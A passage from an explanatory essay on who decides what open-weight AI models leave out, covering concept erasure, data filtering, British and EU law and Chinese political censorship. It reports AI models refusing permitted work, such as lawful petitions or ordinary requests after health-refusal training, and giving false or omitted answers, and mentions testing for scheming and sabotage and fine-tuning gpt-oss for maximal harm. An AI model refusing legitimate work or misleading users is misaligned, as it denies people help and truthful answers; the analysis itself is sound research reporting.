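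Choosing other technical settings also means drawing moral lines. Schramowski and colleagues built a tool with four strength settings that steers a model away from a list of unwanted subjects as it generates each picture, without changing the weights. The weakest setting could suppress nudity in clearly pornographic pictures but might leave it in an oil painting. The medium setting tended to put a naked figure in something like a bikini, and the two strongest added progressively more cloth, until it resembled a dress. The researchers offered a choice because a professional artist and a four-year-old need different settings. A developer who filters the training data has to choose one setting for both of them.

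### What else the model loses

Concept erasure relies on the model's associations with a word, which may be broader than the developer intended. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, tested how five erasure methods, applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4, affect related concepts that the developer wants to keep. After erasing "cat", for example, they asked for tigers and cheetahs, and after erasing Van Gogh's style they asked for Cézanne's. They wrote more than ten prompts for each concept, generated ten pictures per prompt, and used an image classifier to check whether the requested object or style appeared. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which it did, averaged over 10 erased objects and 15 erased artists.

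| Method | Erased object | Similar objects | Erased artist | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 86.5 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| Closed-form edit (UCE) | 41.8 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 |
| Gandikota and colleagues' method | 24.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 22.8 |

The closed-form edit did little damage to similar objects but left the erased object recognisable in over 40 percent of pictures. The other four methods erased more, but they reduced recognition of similar objects by about 20 percentage points. Erasing an artist's style did more damage to similar styles. Receler, the most thorough method, reduced recognition of similar artists from 69.0 to 22.8 percent. If an artist has a right to have their style removed from a model, exercising it could also remove much of the style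 of similar artists who never asked for this.

The pictures also became uglier. The researchers asked 11 people at their own institution to compare 50 pairs of pictures of things that nobody had erased. The participants mostly preferred the unedited model's pictures, even over those from the closed-form edit. The group was small, but automatic measures of distortion showed the same pattern.

One remedy is to specify which related concepts the training should preserve. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" while protecting tigers, panthers and other similar animals, the results for the protected animals improved. However, the more animals they protected, the more the erased concept returned. A developer who wants to erase nudity but preserve statues, bathers and breastfeeding mothers may face the same trade-off, although the experiment did not test those subjects.

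Erasing a broad concept can also leave specific examples that anyone would expect a policy against that concept to cover. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six methods with 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car", built from 79 everyday objects. After they erased a broad concept such as "vehicle", specific examples such as cars still appeared in more than 80 percent of cases across six categories.

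The same methods also made the model worse at drawing other concepts. It drew about 92 percent of the concepts it was supposed to keep before erasure, and between 53 and 68 percent afterwards, depending on the method and on which program checked the pictures. The losses were greatest for concepts close in meaning to the erased one. They were also larger than Amara and colleagues found, particularly for the closed-form edit, perhaps because many of the prompts also specified size, colour and material. Both teams tested everyday objects in Stable Diffusion, so their numbers may not hold for nudity or newer models.

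### Removing documents or words

In language models, the equivalent problem is text that mixes wanted and unwanted knowledge. Rathi and Radford removed medicine and tried to keep biology, and one of their training examples was an article about a water-saving greenhouse that mentioned *E. coli*. A document filter must either keep the medical remark or discard the whole article, while a token filter can hide just the remark.

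To compare token filtering with document filtering, the researchers trained models of 521 million parameters on data from which they had filtered between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens, using many thresholds. They measured how well each model predicted medical papers, which it was meant to predict badly, and biology papers, which it was meant to predict well. For the same loss on medicine, token filtering caused a smaller loss on biology than document filtering did. When the researchers later trained their largest models to refuse health questions, the document-filtered one also refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

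Even a finer filter needs someone to decide what counts as medicine. Rathi and Radford classed virology, anatomy and medical genetics as medical and biochemistry as non-medical, though another team might have divided them differently. They then used AI models for much of the sorting. One language model wrote short descriptions of patterns inside a second model, and a third decided which descriptions were medical. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of the 600 patterns that remained, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. The researchers say they chose these cut-offs mostly by inspection. That is reasonable in an experiment, but people whose field had been removed from a released model would want a better explanation.

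The researchers chose the threshold that maximised a standard formula, 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of removed tokens that are really medical and recall R is the share of medical tokens that the filter removes. The formula gives precision and recall equal importance. Few people would want this seemingly neutral weighting if the subject were biological weapons, where failing to remove a dangerous document could matter far more than removing a harmless one.

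The experiment also shows why vague standards make filtering harder. When the researchers flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively and training larger models, but aggressive filtering made the models worse at everything else. People disagree about what is indecent far more than about whether a sentence is medical. If that disagreement makes the labels inconsistent, a developer will have to discard more harmless material to remove the capability as thoroughly.

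### When removal costs little

Some filters barely affect abilities outside their target. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities after filtering dangerous biology, and Maiwald and colleagues' protein models did nearly as well as before on non-viral proteins. Token filtering left Rathi and Radford's largest models close to random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. It slightly lowered their scores in biology and had no effect on other sciences or the humanities.

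Erasing a concept from an image model can also have fairly contained effects. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) mapped how erasing each concept affected the others, and found that strong effects stayed among concepts with related meanings, except on concepts the model already drew poorly. Before any erasure, the model drew most of the tested concepts correctly almost every time, but it drew oboes and bell towers correctly only about 60 percent of the time. These two got worse whichever concept the researchers erased.

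The results conflict less than they seem to, because the reassuring ones mostly come from tests of abilities only distantly related to the one removed. Removal does little damage to other abilities when the unwanted material has its own vocabulary or appearance, appears mainly in separate documents or pictures, and closely resembles little that people want. Instructions for growing a dangerous virus come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Nudity does not, because it closely resembles other pictures of people, which are among the things users most want to draw. A developer who reports no loss on a general test may not have tested the abilities most similar to the one removed.

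### Who loses most

A filter that applies one threshold to every picture can still affect some groups much more than others. Schramowski and colleagues searched Stable Diffusion's training data for the 100 pictures closest to the phrase "Japanese body", and repeated the search for 49 other countries. For Japan, over 90 percent of the pictures were explicit, compared with an average of 22 percent. Indonesia, Thailand and India were also among the top five. The researchers attribute this to sexualised depictions of Asian women on the English-speaking internet.

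A perfect filter would therefore leave fewer than 10 of the 100 pictures for Japan, compared with an average of 78 across all the countries. It would remove a demeaning association, but also most of what the model could learn from that phrase. Japanese people stand to gain and lose the most from this. The search covered only one English phrase, so it does not show how many pictures of Japanese people the whole collection would lose.

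The strict filter in version 2.0 did reduce explicit pictures. When the researchers prompted the unfiltered version 1.4 with the same phrases, about 35 percent of its pictures were explicit on average, and the figure for Japan was over 75 percent. In version 2.0, the average fell to 12 percent. Stability AI acknowledged that the filter had removed people from the training data but did not say which people.

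Classifiers also make more errors with some groups of people than with others. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) found that three common classifiers wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities, and made more mistakes with younger people and people with lighter skin. A filter with these errors removes more ordinary pictures of women than of men, and would probably remove even more of them at a lower threshold.

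Erasure may disadvantage other groups. If the pattern with oboes and bell towers also holds for people and customs, each erasure will do the most damage to those the model already draws badly. According to Microsoft's page, Stable Diffusion was trained mainly on pictures with English captions and is worse at representing communities that use other languages. None of these studies tested whether erasure widens that gap.

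Leaving the data unfiltered does not treat everyone equally either. *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (2025) tested SDXL-Turbo, a later model from Stability AI, and found that the prompt "Asian body" produced explicit pictures about 75 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for "German body".

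## Who decides now, and by what authority?

The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 chose its filter without approval from any public authority, and loosened it about two weeks later after users complained. As of December 2026, developers still decide most of what open-weight models leave out. Model hosts and payment companies influence which models are easy to find, and lawmakers in Britain and the European Union have begun to ban the supply of some image generators.

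### Missing viruses in biological models

Developers deliberately left some viral data out of the training of two biological AI models. Maiwald and colleagues report that the company EvolutionaryScale excluded a large set of viral proteins from the training data for its protein model, ESM3-open. They also report that the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners trained their genome model, Evo 2, without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals, plants and fungi). Evo 2 could still learn from viruses that infect bacteria.

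Both developers wanted to make their models less useful to someone designing a dangerous virus. The Arc Institute said a co-author's laboratory at Stanford University had helped it with responsible development, so at least some of the advice came from inside the project. No law required either developer to have an outside body approve its list of exclusions.

Evo 2's developers could have excluded a different set of viruses. For their own experiments, Maiwald and colleagues defined five progressively narrower exclusions: all viruses, those that infect eukaryotes, those that infect humans, recognised pathogens of concern, and influenza A alone. Evo 2's exclusion matches the second, so a plant scientist studying a cassava virus loses the same help as someone who wants to alter a human virus. Excluding only human viruses would avoid this loss for the plant scientist, but the model would then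 learn about animal viruses that might one day infect people. The choice requires weighing crop research against the risk of an epidemic, and countries that depend on cassava might weigh them differently from a laboratory in California.

Users also can't tell from a list of excluded viruses which abilities a model has lost. When Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from the training data of their largest model, its predictions of how mutations affect a protein clearly worsened for only one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. The correlation between its predictions and laboratory results fell by 0.34 for that family and by 0.02 for the family that includes influenza.

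Some researchers are working on a method that would let a developer offer a complete model to trusted users and one without dangerous knowledge to the public. They train the model so that the dangerous knowledge collects in a small part of the weights, which the developer can delete before publication. Both versions then come from one training run. The cassava researcher could apply for the complete model, although the developer would still decide whom to trust.

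### OpenAI and Thinking Machines

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss and then tested what an attacker could do with the finished model. According to the gpt-oss model card, the company removed hazardous biological material with filters it had built for GPT-4o. OpenAI therefore reused filters designed for a hosted model on a model it could not recall after release.

OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, describes a test in which researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat and trained the model on them while it had access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on exercises in which it had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text.

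The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights. Outside experts, including the evaluation group METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reviewed the testing method.

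Thinking Machines set out its policy for the Inkling models in July 2026. The company considered it an open research question whether careful selection of training data can reduce dangerous capabilities, and it did not present removal as a solution. Instead, it decides how to release a model by asking how dangerous the model is without its guardrails and whether society is ready for it, for instance whether organisations can patch their software before attackers exploit the flaws. If the answers are unfavourable, the company can offer the model through a monitored service or only to vetted defenders, and publish the weights later. It aims to choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

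Thinking Machines' main reason for openness concerns who should decide. The company argues that every model carries the assumptions and biases of the people who trained it, and that open weights let other people inspect and revise them. The argument works better for refusals than for missing knowledge. A hospital can fine-tune a model that is too reluctant to discuss overdoses, but it would need suitable data to restore pharmacology that the developer had filtered out.

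Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release:

| Tester | What it looked for |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | Violations of Thinking Machines' own rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Harm to vulnerable users, including self-harm, eating disorders and risks to children |
| FAR.AI | Help with hacking and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

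The company's own tests, run in 17 languages, paired harmful requests with similar-looking harmless ones. These tests can show, for example, whether a model behaves worse in Swahili than in English, but not whether Swahili speakers would have classed the same requests as harmful. The outside testers supplied technical expertise, and none had the task of finding out what people in different countries would accept.

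Both companies also judged their models partly by comparing them with models other developers had already published. That may be reasonable for a single release, but the standard can drift. If each of ten successive releases is 2 percent more capable of harm than the one before, each release changes little, but the tenth is about 22 percent more capable of harm than the starting point. Thinking Machines acknowledges part of this problem by treating a finding that Inkling does not advance dangerous capabilities as important but insufficient. It also considered whether the model made existing capabilities easier to use.

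### Rules that a company can revise

OpenAI can revise its decisions more easily for hosted models than for downloadable ones. It publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and rewrote it in October 2026. If a new rule makes the hosted models too cautious about medical questions, OpenAI can amend the rule and retrain them, but it cannot retrain downloaded copies of gpt-oss.

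People can also contest a written rule more easily than a data filter, whose labels and threshold they seldom see. They can quote the rule to OpenAI and check whether the next version is better. Revision limits the harm from mistakes, but it gives users no authority over the rules, because OpenAI alone decides whether to act on their objections.

### Hosts and payment companies

The websites that distribute altered copies of models largely determine how easily people can find them. Civitai is a large site where people share image models and small add-on files that teach a model a new subject or style. In May 2025, it lost its card-payment processor, which objected to sexual material made with AI. That month, it also banned models and images made to depict real people, citing payment companies' requirements and new laws.

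The ban removed files from only one site, and users can upload them elsewhere, but copies become harder to find when a popular site drops them.

A payment company has a weak claim to make this decision for the public. It may refuse customers who could cost it money or damage its reputation, and fake sexual pictures of real people are a strong reason to refuse one. But a website that sells subscriptions has few alternatives to the major card networks. If they all object to nude art, the site may have to drop it even though no legislature has banned it, and no court will hear an appeal.

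### Two British offences

British law already punished people who made or possessed images of child sexual abuse, including AI-generated images, but it did not cover AI models adapted to make them. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which Parliament passed in April 2026, creates offences for these tools. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces, explains that only some of the Act's provisions took effect on 29 June.

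Section 99, now in force, makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer a "thing" for use as a generator of fake intimate images of a person, with a maximum sentence of three years. A thing can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", which is broad enough to cover a file of model weights. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the supplier was supplying it for that use, so suppliers cannot avoid liability by calling a tool something else. British companies can also commit the offence abroad.

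Accused suppliers have a defence if they prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. The Act does not list these steps or mention training data. For a hosted service, the steps might include filters and checks on consent. A developer who publishes weights cannot check anything after the download, so a court would probably look at what the developer did beforehand. It might ask why the developer relied on a filter that users could delete when the developer could also have removed the capability from the model.

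That question may never arise for general-purpose image models, since a reasonable person might not think that a model with thousands of ordinary uses was supplied for making fake nudes. An add-on file trained to undress people in photographs is a much clearer case. Websites that host such files commit no offence if they did not know what a user had uploaded and removed it promptly once they knew. This gives them a reason to delete a file as soon as somebody complains.

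Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which had not come into force by late July 2026, would make it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a generator of child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. It has no defence of having taken reasonable steps, but people who possess or supply a generator would have a defence if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. There is a separate defence for people who received one without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

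That could worry developers, because researchers know that people can misuse ordinary image models in this way. The government says in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The offence is aimed at offenders who adapt models, for example by training them on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. The factsheet describes a web page with links to adapted models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. However, the section itself contains no exemption for developers. They would have to rely on the words "for use", which a court would have to interpret, and on the defence for people who did not know.

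The government can also authorise selected organisations to possess such generators for testing. This matters for removal because a developer cannot show that an ability is gone without testing for it, and a test that finds the ability could produce an illegal image.

### The European Union's prohibition

The European Union went further than Britain on general-purpose models. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence, to prohibit systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Members of the European Parliament approved the amending law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's press release *AI Act*. The vote covered a package of changes, so it does not measure support for this prohibition alone.

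The EU AI Act's ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

For a provider, meaning whoever puts the system on the market, the test works as follows:

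1. If the system's intended purpose is to produce the prohibited material, the provider may not supply it.
2. If the system has another purpose, the question is whether its design, training or abilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without "significant technical modification". If not, the provider may supply it.
3. If they do, the provider needs reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent this outcome, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and must correct misuse that people observe or report.

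Organisations that use a system under their own authority, which the Act calls deployers, break the rule only if they use it for the purpose of producing the prohibited material. An advertising agency may use an image model for posters even if the model's provider failed to install proper safeguards.

The law does not require removal from the weights. The European Union says in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. It mentions safeguards such as cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters on requests and outputs, and systems for reporting abuse. A safeguard is adequate if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably prevents the material or sufficiently reduces its likelihood. The law firm Paul Weiss advises makers of image, video and audio models to prioritize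 filtering training data, classifiers on inputs and outputs, and content moderation.

A company that runs its model as a service can therefore comply by using filters. It is less clear how open-weight developers can comply. A filter supplied with the weights is easy to delete, and according to the recitals, safeguards should account for foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant technical modification. Deleting a few lines of code hardly seems significant. Fine-tuning might be, although it can undo concept erasure within minutes. If regulators treat fine-tuning as a significant modification, developers can comply by erasing the model's ability to produce this material. Otherwise, perhaps no current method is adequate for an open image model that can be made to produce it.

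The recitals make some allowance for open release. When people get around a safeguard, the provider need only take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system, given how it was distributed. An open-weight developer might satisfy this by replacing the download with a safer version. The law firm Cooley notes that there is no exemption for systems already on the market, but nobody can correct the copies people have downloaded.

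It is also unclear whether the ban covers weights at all. It applies to AI systems, and under the AI Act a model becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface. A developer who publishes only weights could argue that the provider is whoever builds an application around them. The Commission may clarify such points in guidelines. It is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to the Swedish news report *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (Techkoll, 2026).

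The law is fairly narrow. It covers the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, so it treats women's and men's chests differently, as some of the detectors described earlier do. It does not cover cartoons, nude pictures that show no identifiable person, or pictures made with the subject's consent. Medical uses can also remain lawful, such as emergency treatment of someone who cannot consent.

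Developers cannot build most of these distinctions into a model's weights, such as whether the person in a photograph agreed to its alteration. A developer who complies by removing the model's ability to generate nudity would also prevent it from making images that the law expressly permits. Users in Brazil and Japan would lose that ability too, just as users abroad inherit Chinese content rules when they download a Chinese model. The European Parliament has a good claim to decide for Europeans, who elect it, but not for users elsewhere, and it did not ask developers to remove all nudity.

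A developer could target the harm more precisely by weakening the model's ability to copy a real person's face from a photograph, but that would also affect people who want to edit pictures of themselves. The developer could also keep the model on its own servers, where filters and consent checks can make finer distinctions.

| Provision | Status | Must a developer change the weights? | What remains uncertain for open weights |
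|---|---|---|---|
| UK, section 99 (fake intimate images) | In force since 29 June 2026 | No, but suppliers may need to prove that they took all reasonable steps | Whether a filter that users can delete is a reasonable step |
| UK, section 72 (child abuse images) | Not in force in late July 2026 | No, and the government says developers are not the target | How courts would read "for use" |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force since 2 December 2026 | No, if other safeguards are reasonable and adequate | Whether fine-tuning is a significant modification, and whether weights alone are a system |

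### Private possession in the United States

An American appeals court has limited how far the government can go against individual users. *United States v. Anderegg*, decided in August 2026, concerns a software engineer whom prosecutors accuse of using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children and sending some of them to a minor. According to the opinion, which Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces, he allegedly installed the model on his laptop and added components that let it draw genitals. If so, a developer's decision to leave out that ability would not have stopped him.

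Prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with transferring them to a minor. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, agreed. It relied on three decisions of the Supreme Court:

- In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court held that a state may not punish people merely for having obscene material in their own homes.
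- In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to punish private possession of sexual images of real children, because such images record abuse and the market for them encourages more.
- In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it refused to extend that reasoning to images made without any child.

The government conceded that Anderegg's images showed no real child, but argued that such images help abusers groom victims, make abuse seem normal, sustain the market for real abuse images, and make real victims harder to identify. The appeals court replied that the Supreme Court had rejected all of these arguments in 2002. The judges expressed misgivings about applying that decision to today's image generators but considered themselves bound by it.

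The ruling may shift attention from users to suppliers because it protects only a narrow right. The judges explained that a right to keep obscene material at home does not include a right to have someone sell or give it to you. If the government cannot punish possession at home, lawmakers who want to prevent such images have more reason to act against people who publish the models and add-ons. The court did not discuss the makers of models, so this is an inference about what lawmakers and prosecutors may do.

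The shift may be modest. The production charge against Anderegg still stands, so prosecutors can still pursue people who generate obscene images at home. The federal law at issue covers visual depictions, and it is not clear that a file of weights counts as one. Congress would probably need to pass a new law to reach suppliers, and banning a general-purpose model would raise its own free-speech questions. Britain has taken a more direct approach, and possessing a model adapted for this purpose will be a crime there once section 72 is in force.

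Two of the three judges joined a separate opinion asking the Supreme Court for guidance. They noted that researchers had found hundreds of images of real abuse in a major collection used to train image generators. They suggested that the reasoning of *Osborne* might apply after all if demand for AI-generated images increases demand for real ones to train on. Courts would then need evidence about what a model was trained on, which depends on how its developer filtered the data.

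## What happens when one state's political standards travel with a model?

The British and European laws target tools for making sexual images of children or of people who did not consent, and few people openly defend such images. Governments also regulate what AI models may write about politics, which people disagree about much more. If a developer builds a political rule into a model's weights, the rule also affects users who live under other governments. Chinese open-weight models are the best test of this so far, because China regulates political answers in detail and its companies publish some of the strongest open models. One of them, GLM-5.2, led the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of hacking skills.

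### What Chinese rules require

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect in August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes them as an extension of the country's existing censorship, in which companies police their own services under the supervision of a state regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. Article 17 requires providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. In 2024, 238 services completed the filing.

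Providers must also ensure that their training data is lawful. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that set numerical thresholds for these duties. A developer should reject a source of text if more than 5 percent of it is illegal or harmful. The model should refuse at least 95 percent of forbidden test questions and no more than 5 percent of permitted ones. The permitted questions cover China's political system, history and national heroes, so the model must give acceptable answers to political questions and cannot refuse them all. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

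The regulator checks compliance. After a campaign between April and July 2025, it reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had become better at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content".

Formally, these rules apply only to services for the public in mainland China, and Article 2 of the Measures exempts developers who do not offer their technology to that public. A company could therefore restrict its Chinese service and publish unrestricted weights for everyone else, though it would have to maintain two models and might still displease the regulator. Foreign users receive the restrictions because companies publish much the same model abroad that they prepared for China.

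### How the models answer

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10 percent (ChatGLM) and 60 percent (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36 percent, while the American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time. The model's origin mattered more than the question's language, so Chinese-language training text cannot explain the whole gap. The gap was also smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, the least restrictive Chinese model, was released before the Measures took effect, which is consistent with regulation causing the refusals. But ChatGLM also has academic origins, and Pan and Xu caution that their comparison does not establish a cause.

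In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) audited DeepSeek's R1 model for omissions as well as refusals. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could compare the two. They asked R1, in Chinese and through DeepSeek's own service, to comment on 646 topics on which Chinese authorities had suppressed at least one article. R1 gave no answer on 12 topics. On another 72, its reasoning dealt with the topic but its answer contained none of the topic's key terms, bringing the total affected to 13 percent. Neither problem occurred with 20 comparison topics, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

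The researchers also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model and asked it for an answer. For 52 of the 286 topics about specific events, the second model's answer included the word "transparency" and R1's did not. This is weaker evidence because two models will word their answers differently even when neither is hiding anything.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a more controlled test on ten models. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition or writing up criticism of a policy. Each request came in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government, for 216 prompts in all. The table gives the percentage that the models refused in English.

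| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. It refused to plan the same petition in Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

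The Chinese models refused 53.7 percent of requests to organise support for the government, compared with 41.7 percent of requests to criticise it without involving anyone else. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The models tolerated less criticism than that research would suggest. Three of the four could usually tell criticism from organising when the researchers asked them to classify the requests, so the refusals do not come from confusing the two.

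When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, the models deflected in 23 percent of political answers, compared with 2 percent in English, by giving heavily qualified help or recommending official channels. A test that counts only outright refusals would therefore make the models look more open in Chinese than they are.

Liu and colleagues found clear evidence that Chinese models treat politics in China differently from politics elsewhere, but not that they are stricter about politics in general. On a separate set of harmful political requests, such as for help rigging an election or planning a coup, the difference between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger than on non-political harmful requests. But when the researchers shuffled the models' nationalities at random, they got a result at least that large 24 percent of the time.

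A benchmark on Taiwan shows how hard it is to measure political bias neutrally. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English. All six Chinese models failed, and DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max got no question right in either language. Only two of the other 11 passed, because a single wrong answer counted as failure. Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature, and a correct answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with one side of a dispute, although a score of zero also reflects models refusing to answer or reciting Beijing's position.

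Ko reports a language bias in 15 of the 17 models, but only 12 scored differently in Chinese and English. DeepSeek Chat answered five of the ten questions correctly in Chinese and one in English, which Ko takes as a possible sign of propaganda aimed at foreigners. This is weak evidence of intent, because the test had only ten questions and only one model showed a statistically significant difference.

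### Suppressed answers and missing knowledge

Ko accessed every model through an online service, and Liu and colleagues could not separate the effects of the weights from those of the services around them. The difference matters when a model is exported, because a filter on a company's own service does not travel with the weights.

Spörer (2026) encountered such a filter in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, which tested 20 models on questions about companies' annual reports. Moonshot's service rejected 20 of the questions to Kimi K2.6 as "high risk". Kimi answered all 20 when Spörer sent them to Moonshot through an intermediary, so the model's weights did not cause the rejections. Eight of the questions concerned Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Six concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically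 sensitive. Such rejections were rare, but an analyst who uses Moonshot's service could be refused an answer about a games company for no apparent reason.

Other restrictions are in the weights. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that R1's political restrictions persist when people run the model on their own machines. They collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 would not answer properly, although none of three American models had flagged them as harmful. For 97.3 percent of these prompts, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock statement favourable to China, and it openly refused the other 2.7 percent.

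Developers have usually suppressed an answer without removing the knowledge behind it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong, a banned religious movement. The models often stated falsehoods but occasionally gave correct details, so the knowledge must be in the weights. The researchers chose questions because one of the models answered them badly, so the results do not show how often Qwen3 misleads ordinary users.

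Some knowledge may actually be missing from the model. Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have left little about certain protests in Chinese web text, and the rules on training data push developers to discard more. How hard it is to restore that knowledge would then depend on how well known the event is. Anyone can find books and articles about Tiananmen to fine-tune a model on. If the only reports of a village protest were posts that censors deleted, there may be no text left to train on.

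### Altered versions of DeepSeek-R1

Because DeepSeek published R1's weights, other companies could change its political answers. In early 2025, the search company Perplexity released a version called R1 1776, after the year of American independence. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* describes how the company identified about 300 censored subjects, gathered 40,000 user prompts about them in several languages, and fine-tuned the model on factual answers. Perplexity tested the new version on more than 1,000 examples and found that it reasoned as well as the original, according to the model's download page, *R1 1776*.

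According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the company also altered R1 using about 350,000 examples on subjects with reported biases and another 110,000 on safety, and the new model answers most of the queries that R1 blocked. R1 itself wrote the reasoning and answers in these training examples, which is further evidence that much of the suppressed knowledge was already in the weights.

These projects show that people can undo a developer's standards without the developer's permission, at least when the developer has only suppressed an answer. A user of a closed model can only complain or switch to another one. But most people cannot alter R1 as Perplexity and Microsoft did, or even run the altered model. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes each, far more than a home computer can hold in memory, so most users need a company to host the model. OpenRouter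 connects users with such hosts, and its listing *MAI DS R1* states that no provider has served Microsoft's version since 12 December 2025.

Someone also has to repeat the work for each new model. Casademunt and colleagues found censorship in later releases too, including Qwen3.5. An altered copy of R1 doesn't help people who use those models.

Users who switch models to avoid one developer's standards accept another developer's standards instead. Perplexity has not disclosed exactly where it got its replacement answers. Its users may reasonably trust an American search company more than the Chinese government on Tiananmen, but they have no more say in what the model tells them.

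### Censorship by export or ordinary bias?

One view is that Chinese open-weight models export censorship. Qiu and colleagues warn of "censorship leakage", in which companies build products on DeepSeek's weights and pass its restrictions on to customers without their knowledge. Older censorship mostly stopped at the border, because a government could give orders only to companies within its reach. Now a student in Kenya using a homework app may get Beijing's account of Taiwan without knowing which model the app runs on. The student cannot vote in China or challenge its regulator in court.

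A state's political standards may carry over only partly when one model is trained to imitate another. DeepSeek trained a version of Llama, an American open model, to imitate R1, and Casademunt and colleagues found that this version stated falsehoods much less often than R1 did.

The opposing view is that every developer embeds the norms of its own society, and that China's are just easier for Western researchers to notice. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures. The models' opinions of them differed between regions, and American models differed among themselves on progressive values. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that models aren't neutral even before fine-tuning, because the training data already reflects the values and omissions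 of the people who wrote it.

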